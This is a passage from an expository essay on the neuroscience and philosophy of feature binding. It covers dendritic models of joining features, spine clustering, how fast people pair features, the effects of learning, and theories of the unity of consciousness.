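NMDA receptors make this possible. Magnesium ions block them while the neuron is at rest. When enough neighbouring synapses are active, the local voltage rises to about −50 millivolts and the block begins to lift. Current then flows in, which raises the voltage and lifts the block further. This produces a plateau potential, a rise in voltage that lasts for tens to hundreds of milliseconds and makes the whole neuron more likely to fire.

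Trpevski and colleagues simulated a neuron from the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps link actions with their outcomes. With its synapses arranged as in the table, the model neuron performed perfectly, but only when its plateaus were all-or-none. In this model, that depended on glutamate spilling out of the active synapses onto nearby receptors. Without the spillover, the response grew gradually with the number of active synapses, and the neuron also fired for the wrong fruits. Nobody knows whether plateaus in a living brain are all-or-none, or whether any single neuron solves this problem.

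Branches can also solve it in the opposite way, by saturating, so that two active features on a branch have no more effect than one. Suppose red and banana share one branch, and yellow and strawberry share the other. A red banana then activates one branch, while a red strawberry activates both and has twice the effect. Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013), in *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions*, proved that a neuron with enough branches of either kind can compute any rule in which an extra active input never silences the neuron. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing feature binding through dendritic networks of a single neuron*, solved a related task with a simulated Purkinje cell, a large neuron of the cerebellum, whose branches also combine inputs into less than their sum.

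### Moving synapses to the right branch

These solutions assume that the synapses are already in the right places. Bartlett Mel (1992), in *The Clusteron*, showed how a neuron might arrange them. His model has one long branch on which the effect of each active synapse is multiplied by the number of active synapses in its neighbourhood, counting itself, so a synapse active alone contributes 1 and two active neighbours contribute 2 each. After every pass through a set of training patterns, synapses that were seldom active along with their neighbours swap places at random, and the rest stay where they are.

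Mel trained a clusteron with 17,000 synapses on 1,000 random patterns, each of which activated 100 synapses. He then copied the arrangement onto a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron. Trained patterns produced three times as many spikes as new ones, although both activated the same number of synapses and the synapses were no stronger on average. Mel added that such massive rearrangement wasn't strictly necessary, because if each axon could reach many neurons, strengthening the synapses that happened to be well placed could achieve much of the same effect.

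The arrangement of synapses also increases a neuron's capacity for memories. Suppose a neuron has two branches with two synapses each, and receives one synapse from each of the four fruit inputs. If it only adds its inputs, moving synapses between branches doesn't change its response. If its branches respond nonlinearly, its response depends on whether red shares a branch with strawberry, banana or yellow. Across all the ways to fill the four places, including those that repeat inputs, the neuron that only adds has 35 distinguishable states and the one with nonlinear branches has 55.

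Poirazi and Mel did this count in *Memory Capacity of Linear vs. Nonlinear Models of Dendritic Integration* for a neuron of realistic size, with 10,000 synapses from 400 inputs. They predicted that nonlinear branches would raise its capacity 23-fold, and their simulations reached 15-fold. All the synapses had the same strength, and the neuron learned by replacing those that contributed least to correct answers. The learning rule needed an error signal and tried out replacements one at a time.

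Limbacher and Legenstein (2020), in *Emergence of Stable Synaptic Clusters on Dendrites Through Synaptic Rewiring*, modeled rewiring without the error signal. Their model assigns a number to every possible synapse. While the number is negative, there is no synapse and the number drifts at random. If it becomes positive, a synapse forms, and the number sets its strength. Whenever a branch has a plateau potential, its active synapses strengthen and its inactive ones weaken, and the weakest disappear. A soft limit keeps each branch to about 20 synapses.

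The simulated neuron had 12 branches and 320 possible inputs, divided into eight groups of 40 that were active at different times. After 17 simulated minutes, in which each group had been active about 250 times, most branches received nearly all their input from a single group. On average, 6.36 of the eight groups had a cluster of synapses somewhere on the neuron. This rose to 7.40 when each of the neuron's spikes also slightly weakened the synapses that had just been active, which made several branches less likely to specialise in the same group. No clusters formed when the branches could not produce plateaus.

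Clusters also formed, up to a point, when scenes contained several things. The average was 6.08 groups when two were active in every scene and 4.08 when four were. The model could separate the groups because their combinations kept changing. Von der Malsburg thought associative learning would need this kind of comparison across many scenes.

But the fruit task is different, because a red strawberry and a red banana share all the inputs for red, whereas the eight groups had no neurons in common. If the four fruits are equally common, red is active with strawberry exactly as often as with banana, so a rule that clusters inputs that are active together would not favor either pairing. When the groups appeared one after another in long blocks, the model stored 6.92 of them if they were separate but only 4.52 if any two shared about an eighth of their neurons. The rule should do better if most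 strawberries are red, but a neuron that has to respond to an arbitrary pairing would need some feedback about which pairing is the right one.

### Changing strengths alone

Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, asked whether synapses need to move for a neuron to join features. They placed 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses at random on a detailed model of a cortical neuron and let only their strengths change. A teaching signal indicated whether the neuron should have fired. The features were colours and shapes, such as green and triangle, and each activated its own random set of synapses.

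After training, the model was right 81 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent (close to chance) for a version with all its synapses at the cell body. On the branches nearest the cell body, the strong synapses for a wanted pair ended up on the same branch, because the rule strengthened synapses that happened to share one. A version whose NMDA receptors lacked the magnesium block still scored 78 per cent, so plateaus mattered less than one might expect. Both scores are only a little above the 75 per cent that adding inputs can achieve in principle, though the version with all its synapses at the cell body, which does add its inputs, stayed far below that when trained with this rule.

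Khodadadi, Trpevski and colleagues (2025), in *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities*, returned to the striatal neuron and the fruit task. Their teaching signal was dopamine, a chemical that midbrain neurons release in the striatum in response to reward. When the neuron fired for a wanted fruit, a peak of dopamine strengthened the active synapses, and when it fired for an unwanted one, a pause in dopamine weakened them. In some runs, inhibitory synapses could change too. The researchers counted the task as solved when the score passed 87.5 per cent.

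| Where the synapses were | Inhibitory synapses change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In clusters, at most three features on a branch | No | solved in 18 of 18 layouts |
| In clusters, all four features on at least one branch | No | solved in 5 of 13 |
| In clusters, all four features on at least one branch | Yes | solved in 7 of 13 |
| At random over 30 branches | No | average score about 65 per cent |
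| At random over 30 branches | Yes | near 100 per cent in 5 of 31 layouts, about 75 per cent in 22 |

A branch with all four features often failed to settle on one pair, or learned the pair that the other branch already had. The random layouts failed because they put too few synapses for the same fruit on each branch. With 40 synapses for each feature spread over 30 branches, a branch received fewer than three on average for red and strawberry together, whereas in the clustered layouts it could receive ten. The neuron usually learned one of its two fruits and missed the other, even though Khodadadi and colleagues had helped the scattered synapses by letting glutamate spillover act along a whole branch, an assumption they call hypothetical.

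Strengthening therefore works well when the right synapses are already grouped together, and rewiring could group them. Poirazi and Mel's rule replaces synapses according to whether the neuron responds correctly, and it is the closest of these models to what the fruit task requires.

### Do new spines form clusters?

Some evidence from living animals suggests that synapses gather in this way. The review *Input clustering and the microscale structure of local circuits* describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained month-old mice on a new forelimb task for four days and imaged neurons in the motor cortex. A third of the new spines appeared next to one another, and these lasted longer than the rest. When the mice learned a different task as adults, the new clusters formed mostly apart from the old ones.

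According to the review *Dendritic Spine Plasticity*, Frank and colleagues found that more than 42 per cent of new spines in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, were in clusters after animals had repeatedly learned about a context. Their own paper, *Hotspots of dendritic spine turnover facilitate clustered spine addition*, reports that animals whose spines turned over faster before training later learned better and grew more clusters. A genetic change that sped up turnover also improved learning and increased clustering, which makes it less likely that the link is a coincidence.

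*Lack of change in CA1 dendritic spine density or clustering in rats*, however, reports no increase in spine clustering in part of the hippocampus after rats learned a maze. The experiment used stained tissue, so the researchers could not follow individual spines and might have missed a rearrangement that left the overall pattern unchanged.

The clusters in the images are also much smaller than those in the models. Most were pairs of neighbouring spines, according to *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice*, while Khodadadi and colleagues' model neuron needed about eight active synapses of ordinary strength to produce a plateau. A new pair might complete a group of older synapses, but it could hardly form a working cluster by itself. The images also don't show what the spines respond to. Knott and colleagues found new spines that shared an axon, and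 if that axon signalled red, two neighbouring synapses from it would strengthen the response to red without joining it to any shape.

Recordings of neural activity provide more relevant evidence. Limbacher and Legenstein cite work by Cichon and Gan, who found that learning different movements produced electrical events on different branches of neurons in the mouse motor cortex. When the researchers disrupted this separation, the mice could still learn a new movement but got worse at an earlier one. This supports the idea that branches specialise, at least by task, but it doesn't show that a branch joins two features of one object.

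### Two fruits at once

The fruit task presents only one fruit at a time, so it leaves out the superposition catastrophe. A yellow strawberry beside a red banana activates the same four inputs as a red strawberry beside a yellow banana, so the neuron fires for both pairs, however its synapses are arranged.

The neuron can distinguish the scenes if its inputs also encode location. One branch could receive red and strawberry inputs from the left, another could receive the same pair from the right, and two more could do the same for yellow and banana. With a yellow strawberry on the left and a red banana on the right, every branch gets just one of its two inputs, so the neuron stays silent. This one cell does what hierarchical models of vision do in two layers, but it needs two branches for every location. A hundred locations would take 200 branches, and the striatal model had 30 available for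 its synapses.

Timing could also separate the fruits, if there were a fairly long gap between the signals from one and those from the other. In Trpevski and colleagues' model, spikes spread over 30 milliseconds still combine on a branch, and spilled glutamate goes on acting for about a tenth of a second. Signals from two groups of neurons firing 12 milliseconds apart, as in the earlier example of synchrony, would therefore merge. Attention that moved from one fruit to the other would separate their signals on these branches better than a gamma rhythm would.

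Bicknell and Häusser found that timing helped a great deal. When each feature had its own pattern of brief bursts, the model became nearly perfect on the task with four pairs. On a harder task with 49 pairs, even the neuron with all its synapses at the cell body scored 89 per cent, against 90 for the one with branches and plateaus. This is consistent with the proof about summing neurons, which assumes a single total. A neuron whose inputs vary over time has a new total at each moment, and learning can adjust the synapse strengths so that the signals for a wanted pair peak together.

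However, each pattern of bursts belonged to a feature, not to an object. Red would arrive with the same pattern whether the strawberry or the banana was red, so two fruits together would be as ambiguous as before. Timing can separate them only if it marks which fruit a signal comes from. Shadlen and Movshon's objection then applies again, that something else must first work out the grouping.

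## Can rewiring join features that meet for the first time?

Once a neuron has the right synapses on the right branches, it can respond to a red strawberry as soon as one appears. Those synapses take time to arrange, but someone who sees a turquoise strawberry for the first time sees its colour and shape together immediately. Rewiring could explain binding only if it were fast enough, worked for new combinations and handled several objects at once.

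### How fast people can pair features

Researchers use alternating displays to measure how fast vision can pair features. One display might switch between red stripes tilted left and green stripes tilted right, and another between red stripes tilted right and green stripes tilted left. Vision blurs very fast changes together, and the two displays look the same once blurred. People can tell them apart only if their vision can pair colour with tilt as fast as the display switches.

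Holcombe and Cavanagh (2001), in *Early binding of feature pairs for visual perception*, found that people could tell which colour went with which tilt in extremely fast displays when the two features were in the same place. When the features were in separate places, the display had to run about ten times more slowly. Holcombe (2009), in *Seeing slow and seeing fast*, put the limits at about 20 cycles a second for one place and under 3 for separate places. Each cycle contains two pictures, so a picture lasts about 25 milliseconds in the first case and at least 170 in the second.

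Holcombe and Cavanagh concluded that neurons early in the visual system already respond to combinations of colour and tilt, which would leave nothing to join afterwards. The Salk Institute's *The time it takes to reassemble the world* (2007) describes an experiment by Clara Bodelón, John Reynolds and a colleague that suggests otherwise. The researchers began with displays so fast that the stripes were invisible, then slowed them. People first made out the tilt, then both colour and tilt. They could tell which colour had which tilt only when the displays were slower still. The extra step took about a hundredth of a second.

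Even the 25-millisecond figure may make pairing look faster than it is, because the pictures in these displays repeat many times and people could add up weak evidence from each cycle. Blaževski, Stein and Scholte (2024), in *Feature binding is slow*, varied the number of cycles in three experiments and concluded that people pair the features of one object slowly. (Scholte also co-wrote *Beyond binding*, which plays down the binding problem.) Ishaq and Goddard (2026), in *Attention biases the appearance of rapidly alternating stimuli*, explain the fast pairing differently. Between roughly 5 and 20 cycles a second, people seem to see two translucent surfaces at once, and could pair colour with tilt by attending to one surface. In Ishaq and Goddard's experiments, a picture that attracted attention seemed to be on the screen for a larger share of the time. Participants judged which colour was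 dominant rather than which features went together, so this supports the explanation only indirectly.

For features in separate places, the limit seems to come from signals that travel back to early visual areas. In *Neural limits of temporal feature binding in human visual cortex*, Schönemann, Merkel and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people a disc whose upper half was red or green and whose lower half had tilted stripes. People did best when the picture changed four or five times a second, and were guessing at about 7.5 changes a second. The researchers then recorded the magnetic fields from brain activity in 45 of them. Activity rose in V1 and V2 about 60 milliseconds after each change, in V4 and a neighbouring area at about 85, and again in V1 and V2 at about 120. This second rise ended at about 150 milliseconds, and accuracy fell to chance when the next picture arrived before then.

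The table compares these times with measurements of growing synapses from earlier sections.

| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People pair colour and tilt in one place, in repeating displays | about 25 milliseconds per picture | Holcombe |
| People pair colour and tilt in separate places | 200 to 250 milliseconds per picture | Schönemann and colleagues |
| A spine's head swells to nearly full size in brain slices from very young mice | about 6 seconds | Kwon and Sabatini |
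| New filopodia appear in slices of developing hippocampus | up to 20 minutes | Maletic-Savatic and colleagues |
| A new spine reliably has a synapse in adult mice | 4 days | Knott and colleagues |

The fastest growth in the table takes about 30 times as long as pairing two separate features, and growth in the developing hippocampus takes thousands of times as long. But some pairings emerge over more than one picture. In Schönemann and colleagues' recordings, the second rise in V1 and V2 strengthened over the first second or two as people attended to one of the colours. That is long enough for the rapid changes in synaptic strength described earlier, but not for adult neurons to grow a synapse.

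### New combinations

In 2009 the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen distinguished hardwired binding from on-demand binding. *The Importance of Being Relevant* likens this distinction to an earlier one by Crick and Koch. Hardwired binding joins the features of familiar things, such as faces and animals, through connections that are mostly learned rather than innate and that stay much the same from one glance to the next. On-demand binding joins features in arbitrary pairings and always needs attention.

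VanRullen tried to explain why people can recognise natural objects and scenes while their attention is elsewhere, even though the same objects don't pop out when people search for them in a crowded display. He proposed that learned connections can identify one object without attention, but that several objects within a neuron's receptive field compete, and attention then has to settle the competition.

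Rewiring is a plausible source of these learned connections. It is a less plausible explanation for the turquoise strawberry, because no earlier experience could have caused a synapse to grow for that combination. A defender could argue that rewiring in childhood built the broadly tuned neurons that, through coarse coding, identify combinations nobody has seen before. In support, the people Peter Tse and colleagues trained got better at finding conjunctions they had not practised. But that rewiring would only prepare the brain for new combinations. The brain would still join the features through existing connections, without new growth.

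### Two people in a room

Suppose Anna and Ben are both in view and Anna is speaking to a friend of theirs. In the friend's brain, lasting connections link Anna's face and voice to her concept cells, and Ben's face and voice to his. Seeing the two faces activates both sets of concept cells. In Czappa and colleagues' model, concept cells also activate the sensory cells linked to them, so Ben's concept cells may activate the cells for his voice even though he is silent. The active cells would then represent both faces, both people and both voices, and the same cells would be active if Ben were speaking instead. The connections encode which voice belongs to whom, but not which voice the friend is hearing.

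The sound of Anna's voice would probably excite the cells for her voice more strongly than Ben's concept cells excite the cells for his, and the friend could use this difference to tell who is speaking. But this works only while people sound like themselves. If Ben does an impression of Anna, the lasting connections lead from the voice to Anna, while the friend has to join it to Ben's moving lips. Lasting connections also can't help the friend remember who is wearing which hat if Anna and Ben have just put on borrowed ones, one red and one blue. In both cases, the friend needs information from that moment about what is where, and when.

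Timing is one source of such information, but pairing by timing is slow. According to Holcombe, people can pair sights with sounds only up to about 4 cycles a second, or 125 milliseconds for each item. He thought a single late stage of processing might set both this limit and the limits for pairing separate visual features.

Objects seen together don't always interfere with each other. In *Binding is a local problem for natural objects and scenes*, VanRullen, Reddy and Fei-Fei (2005) attributed interference between familiar objects to how close together they are. If Anna and Ben stand well apart, different neurons can respond to each face. Learned connections could then identify both people without attention, but those connections still wouldn't link each person to the right hat.

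### What practice changes

If rewiring gradually takes over from on-demand binding, practice with a conjunction should make it easier to perceive, and the improvement should last. Yashar and Carrasco (2016), in *Rapid and long-lasting learning of feature binding*, trained people to find one conjunction of features in a brief display, then asked them to find another made from the same features. A short period of training substantially improved their performance. The improvement carried over to the new target if that conjunction had been among the distractors during training, but not if its features had appeared only in other combinations. So people had learned something about the pairing as well as the separate features.

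The improvement lasted for up to 16 months, but by then it was specific to the conjunction people had trained on. The early gain came too soon for many new synapses to have contributed. The later gain lasted long enough to suggest a stable physical change, but the experiment measured only behaviour, so the change could be new connections or lasting changes in old ones. The specificity contrasts with Tse and colleagues' results, so what carries over may depend on what people train on and for how long.

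Seeing a conjunction repeatedly isn't always enough to learn it. Nithin George and Tobias Egner tested whether people learn a combination of colour and orientation they have seen but not searched for. Learning carried over when the training displays varied a lot, but not when the target popped out, which made the combination irrelevant to the task.

Colzato, Raffone and Hommel (2006), in *What do we learn from binding features?*, tested the link between learning and on-demand binding more directly. *Theory of Event Coding (TEC) V2.0* describes their method, in which people saw a coloured shape, then another that repeated its colour, its shape, both or neither. People did worse when only one feature repeated than when both repeated or both changed. The usual explanation is that when a red circle follows a red square, seeing red again brings back the square, which conflicts with the circle.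 The size of the drop in performance therefore indicates how firmly the first colour and shape were joined.

The researchers made two of the four combinations more common than the others. People learned which were common, but this didn't make the pairings stronger or faster to form. It did change how much attention people gave to colour or to shape, which affected which features they joined. With practice, the pairings of arbitrary colours and shapes became unstable, but the pairing of a banana or a strawberry with its colour stayed strong. Real objects may differ because people have seen them for years, but researchers can't tell from a laboratory session how long the change took.

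*Feature binding in short-term memory and long-term learning* (2019) describes an experiment by Robert Logie, James Brockmole and Annelies Vandenbroucke in which people had to spot changes in paired features. After 60 repetitions of the same pairings, they were no better at it, although other conditions did produce learning. People must have joined the features each time to do the task, so joining features on demand doesn't automatically leave a lasting trace that helps next time.

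But a task can also miss learning that has happened. Sacripante, Della Sala and Logie (2022), in *Long-term learning and forgetting of feature binding in verbal free recall*, showed 120 people the same six coloured shapes 24 times. The 59 who didn't notice the repetition hardly improved during the session. A day, a week or a month later, they could still recall some of the shapes.

Links between a stimulus and a response are similarly temporary. Rudolph and Rothermund (2026), in *When does binding become learning, if it ever does?*, tested 163 people who responded to coloured words. Each uninterrupted repetition strengthened the link, but a single conflicting trial eliminated the effect. If the same is true of visual features, repetition may strengthen the memory of recent events without building a stable connection.

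### Amnesia

In 2010, Alan Baddeley, Richard Allen and Faraneh Vargha-Khadem reported that a patient with amnesia from hippocampal damage could also join colours and shapes into new pairs and hold them briefly, but formed no lasting memory of them.

Results from another patient, KA, suggest that this ability depends on how the features appear. *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* compares remembering the colour and shape of a single object with remembering a separate colour and shape as a pair. In the single-object task, KA recognised about as many colours as healthy people at the first attempt (17 against an average of 17.3) and nearly as many shapes (16 against 17.3). When the features were separate, he recognised 15 colours against 17.1, and 13 shapes against 16.6. Because he remembered fewer of the separate features themselves, the result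 doesn't isolate a problem with joining them.

The cases suggest that people can use a new pairing of features in one object without first storing it permanently in the hippocampus. But the cases are a poor test of rewiring, because people with hippocampal damage can still grow synapses in the cortex.

### What wiring could contribute

In the strongest version of the rewiring view, wiring stores which features usually belong together, and this knowledge shapes or speeds the binding that other mechanisms carry out. This version does not require synapses to grow during a glance. *The Importance of Being Relevant* quotes an account by Murre and colleagues in which the features people join temporarily determine what they eventually store, and this stored knowledge then affects what they join next.

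A simple model shows how the stored knowledge could help. Suppose that every 50 milliseconds of looking multiplies the odds of the correct pairing over the wrong one by four, and that a person perceives a pairing once its odds reach 100 to 1. An arbitrary pairing starts at even odds and takes 200 milliseconds. If experience already favours the correct pairing by 25 to 1, as it might for a red strawberry beside a yellow banana, 50 milliseconds is enough. If the colours are swapped, the odds start at 25 to 1 against the correct pairing, and the person needs 300 milliseconds. A short glance would then often produce the usual pairing by mistake.

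This view fits the stable pairings of features in bananas and strawberries, and it gives rewiring a role that doesn't depend on speed. Colzato and colleagues' finding that learning didn't speed up binding counts against it, at least for combinations that people have practised only briefly. The view also doesn't explain how vision gathers the evidence, which vision would have to do without help from memory for the arbitrary pairing.

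### Experiments that could separate the views

The most direct test would block the formation of new spines in an animal's visual cortex and then measure how well it pairs features. The animal would first learn to tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Researchers would then block spine growth and test the animal on these two scenes and on combinations it had never seen. They would also train it on some of the new combinations for several days. The animal would still have to detect each colour and shape normally.

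| View | New combinations at first sight | Improvement over days of training | Combinations learned before the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| New synapses join features during perception | animal fails | none | intact |
| New synapses store learned pairings | intact | small or short-lived | intact |
| New synapses play no part in binding | intact | normal | intact |

For the middle result, researchers would also need to check what the drug or genetic tool does. The engineered protein described earlier stops existing spines from enlarging, so it would impair learning even if new spines were irrelevant. They would need one group in which only spine formation was blocked and another in which only enlargement was blocked. They could then try to remove only the new spines that grew during training. If the animal lost the trained combinations but could still join new ones, that would be strong evidence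 that rewiring stores pairings.

A related test would need no interference with the brain. People would practise one pairing of a colour and a tilt in separate places for weeks, then return to the alternating display. If learned connections let them bypass the feedback to V1 and V2, they should be able to report the practised pairing at more than 7.5 changes a second, but not an unpractised one. If practice only helps them attend to the right colour, they should still fail to report either pairing when the next picture arrives before the feedback has finished.

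## Would an account of feature binding explain the unity of experience?

Even if these experiments succeed, and researchers can show how the brain assigns each colour to the right shape in any scene, it isn't obvious that this would explain the unity of experience. A person looking at a red square and a blue circle may also hear a dog barking and feel hungry, all as parts of one experience.

Philosophers were arguing about unity long before anyone knew that the brain registers colour and motion in different places. René Descartes held that the mind has no parts and concluded that it can't be made of matter. Immanuel Kant was more interested in synthesis, his name for the mind's activity of joining what it receives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), Kant seems to have thought that people can tie their experiences into a single consciousness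 of the world only if they can apply certain basic concepts to them. An earlier version of the entry says he rejected Descartes's argument because unity would be just as mysterious in a mind without parts as in one with many parts working together.

William James denied that many feelings can add up to one. In 1890 he imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence". He concluded that awareness of the whole alphabet is a twenty-seventh state that replaces the 26 awarenesses of single letters and isn't their sum.

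If the neurons for red and square were like James's men, making them fire in step would be like asking the men to think of their words at the same moment. Sending their signals to a conjunction neuron would be like having the men whisper their words to a thirteenth man, who would know the sentence while the other twelve still had one word each. The comparison has a weakness, because each man has a mind of his own and few people think a neuron does. Someone could believe that one person's experiences combine without believing that separate minds do. James's example makes it hard to take combination for granted, but it doesn't prove that combination within one brain is impossible.

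### Kinds of unity

Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, distinguish several ways in which two experiences can belong together.

| Kind of unity | Two experiences have it when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unity of an object | they present features of the same thing | the red and the rectangular shape of a book |
| Unity of space | they present things in the same space | a car to the left of a tree |
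| Unity of the subject | the same subject has both at the same time | one person's headache and plans for lunch |
| Phenomenal unity | they are parts of a single experience that includes both | seeing a book while feeling a pain |

Feature binding would explain unity of an object, which experiences have when they seem to be of the same thing. A hallucinated red book has this unity, but the sight of a car and the noise of its engine lack it if the noise seems to come from somewhere else. Most pairs of experiences, such as seeing a book's colour and hearing a bird's song, also lack it. A mood such as melancholy may not seem to be anywhere, in which case it lacks unity of space as well. Unity of the subject covers everything a person experiences, but only because Bayne and Chalmers define it that way.

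Phenomenal unity is meant to be a substantial notion that applies to all of a subject's experiences. There is something it is like to see a book and something it is like to feel a pain. Bayne and Chalmers add that there is something it is like to have both experiences at once, and that this larger experience contains the other two. Their unity thesis is that this necessarily holds for all the experiences a subject has at one time. They aren't certain the thesis is true, but they find it very hard to conceive of it being false.

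The unity thesis is a substantive claim, since a similar claim about beliefs would be false. Someone can believe that the shop shuts at five and that it is ten past five, and still set off for the shop because he has never combined the two beliefs into one. According to the unity thesis, nothing like this can happen with experiences.

Bayne and Chalmers also distinguish phenomenal unity from access unity. Two pieces of information have access unity if a person can use them together in speech, reasoning and action. Their main example is an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960, in which he very briefly flashed three rows of four letters. People asked to report all twelve letters got about 4.5 right. When a tone just after the flash indicated which row to report, they got about 3.3 of its four letters, whichever row it was. Roughly ten letters (three rows of 3.3) were therefore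 briefly available, but people could use fewer than half of them together.

Bayne and Chalmers think that when people see an array of letters but can report only some of them, access unity breaks down while phenomenal unity survives. There is presumably something it is like to see the whole array, whether each letter looks sharp or hazy. Bayne and Chalmers admit that people may have access to all the letters until reporting some of them destroys access to the rest. Even so, a brain could easily be built with a bottleneck that prevents joint access. If phenomenal unity can survive such a bottleneck, explaining how information becomes jointly available doesn't automatically explain phenomenal unity.

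### Two binding problems

Revonsuo similarly distinguished two kinds of binding. He used "stimulus-related binding" for any process by which the brain represents several features as coming from one object, whether or not the person is aware of it. He used "consciousness-related binding" for the process that produces a unified experience. He argued that either can occur without the other. Gray and colleagues found synchrony in anaesthetised cats, which presumably had no experiences to unify, while dreamers see whole objects that aren't there.

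The dreams are the better example. The cats are weak evidence that binding occurs without consciousness, because the synchrony may not have bound any features. But they do show that researchers can't treat synchrony as a sign of unified experience.

In a study published in 1997, Revonsuo and colleagues looked for consciousness-related binding in eight people. They used an autostereogram, a picture that looks like scattered dots until the viewer's eyes align in the right way. A solid shape then appears, so the experience changes while the picture stays the same. Activity near 40 hertz, measured on the scalp, was no stronger while people steadily saw the shape than while they saw only dots. But it rose briefly between 500 and 300 milliseconds before people pressed a button to report that the shape had appeared.

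Revonsuo concluded that synchrony helps to build a unified percept but doesn't sustain it. If so, explaining how the brain builds the percept would leave open which brain state corresponds to the unified experience that follows. The timing is uncertain, though, because people take a few hundred milliseconds to press a button, so the rise in synchrony may have coincided with the shape's appearance. With eight people and scalp electrodes, the study could also have missed a small or local difference during steady viewing.

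The earlier example of a sorting machine suggests that a theory could explain feature binding without explaining why anyone experiences a red square. But every theory of the brain faces that question, so it gives no special reason to doubt theories of binding.

A more specific argument concerns the scope of feature binding. Hunger and barking aren't properties of one object, so feature binding can't join them. Feature binding must also keep the red square apart from the blue circle, although the person sees both in one scene. In the earlier example of synchrony, the neurons for the circle fired 12 milliseconds after those for the square. If things belonged to the same experience only when their neurons fired in step, the square and the circle would belong to different experiences. A mechanism that distinguishes objects by when their neurons fire therefore needs another mechanism to bring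 the objects together.

Defenders can reply that binding happens at many levels. *Mindmelding* (Hirstein, 2012) lists five, from joining signals into features, through objects and whole surroundings, to joining perceptions with emotions and memories in a full conscious state. Binding would then cover the whole of experience, but the same mechanism may not work at every level. Christof Koch tentatively assumed that one or a few mechanisms serve all aspects of consciousness, while Randall O'Reilly and colleagues argued that the brain has many specialised ones. If O'Reilly is right, knowing how the brain joins colour to shape may do little to explain how it joins hunger to the sound of barking.

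Hirstein also takes being conscious together to be transitive, meaning that if hunger is conscious together with barking, and barking with the red square, then hunger is conscious together with the red square. Synchrony isn't transitive. If spikes count as synchronous when they fall within 5 milliseconds of each other, spikes at 0 and 4 milliseconds are synchronous, and so are spikes at 4 and 8, but spikes at 0 and 8 are not. Synchrony of this kind can't be the same relation as phenomenal unity unless phenomenal unity can also fail to be transitive. The philosopher Susan Hurley discussed this possibility, called partial unity, in which a person might experience red together with heat, and red together with dizziness, but not heat together with dizziness. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that partial unity makes no sense.

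### Binding without awareness

Joining features may not be enough to produce a unified experience, because it seems to happen outside awareness too. In *Consciousness is not necessary for visual feature binding* (2015), Keizer, Hommel and Lamme showed people a Gabor patch, a blurred patch of stripes, and sometimes used masking images to keep it out of awareness. They measured binding through its effects on behaviour. The patch's orientation and location appeared to be joined even when people were unaware of the patch.

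This is a relatively easy pairing, because a V1 neuron that prefers tilted stripes already responds to them in only one place. Joining the colour and shape of one object while another is in view would be a harder test. There is also evidence that unconscious vision does less to join features. *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context* reports that people must be aware of separate shapes for the shapes to produce illusory outlines between them, where nothing is drawn. Its introduction adds that other researchers have failed to replicate several claims about complex unconscious vision. According to *The role of awareness in shaping responses in human visual cortex*, V1 still encodes the tilt of stripes that people can't see, but unconscious vision may do less to combine local features into a whole.

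Studies of patients with brain damage support the same conclusion. In *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, Treccani (2018) reviews studies of patients who join lines into shapes in parts of space where they report seeing nothing. She found no evidence that they also join arbitrary pairings of colour and shape there.

Treccani and colleagues tested a patient with unilateral neglect, who failed to notice things on one side. The patient responded to the colour of a central target while a second item, the flanker, appeared beside it. The flanker's colour and side both affected reaction times, even when the patient was unaware of the flanker. When it appeared on the neglected side, the two effects added together. When it appeared on the other side, the effect of its colour depended on its position, as in healthy people. This happens when people perceive colour and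 position as belonging to one object. Treccani inferred that without attention the brain registers colour and position as though they came from different objects. She proposed that joining features to a place may be necessary for becoming aware of an object, but the experiment involved only one patient.

On this evidence, some kinds of joining occur without experience, but the kind most relevant to the red square and blue circle may not. Feature binding could then be necessary but not sufficient for experiencing objects.

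### Unity without correct binding

Patients with Bálint's syndrome show how much feature binding can fail while experience still seems unified. RM often saw letters in the wrong colours, but he described a single, unstable scene. Even when a colour seems to float beside a letter, the person sees the two together. Revonsuo describes similar patients who can recognise a butterfly but can't point to it, as though space had shrunk to the object they are attending to. These patients have lost much of the unity of space, and in some cases the unity of objects too. People with some forms of face blindness see the parts of a face without seeing the whole. One said that he could see the eyes, nose and mouth clearly but "they just don't add up".

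Nobody has shown that phenomenal unity survives in Bálint's patients. If a patient had two separate experiences at once, only one of them might control speech, and the patient would probably give the same report as someone with a single experience. The same problem arises in interpreting patients whose brain hemispheres were surgically disconnected. Bálint's patients do show that experience can seem unified without *correct* binding, but an illusory conjunction is still a bound object, so they don't show that experience can be unified with no binding at all.

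Rangelov and Zeki (2014), in *Non-binding relationship between visual features*, tested whether healthy people sometimes fail to bind features. Participants attended to a single coloured bar, shown briefly, and reported its colour or its tilt. If vision always joins the two, accuracy for one should go with accuracy for the other. People who perceive each feature correctly on 80 per cent of trials would perceive both correctly on 64 per cent if the two perceptions were independent, and on 80 per cent if they always succeeded or failed together. Rangelov and Zeki found that they were independent and concluded that attention doesn't always bind features.

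The test can't show that people saw a colour and a tilt that weren't joined. A person might see one tilted red bar and then make independent errors in remembering or reporting its colour and tilt. Accuracy measures what information people can use, so it bears more directly on access unity than on how the bar looked.

### What synchrony and attention leave out

In *Disambiguation, binding, and the unity of visual consciousness*, the philosopher Eric LaRock argues that synchrony and attention may disambiguate features, that is, determine which colour goes with which shape. But he finds it difficult to see how either could fully explain why a person experiences the features as one object.

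LaRock proposes that a unified percept emerges when lower, intermediate and higher levels of the visual system interact, and that it can't be reduced to any one area or ability. He suggests testing this by disturbing the levels with magnetic pulses or masking images. Such a test could show that unified perception depends on the interaction, but his objection to synchrony would also apply to his own account, since the levels of a brain could interact without any experience.

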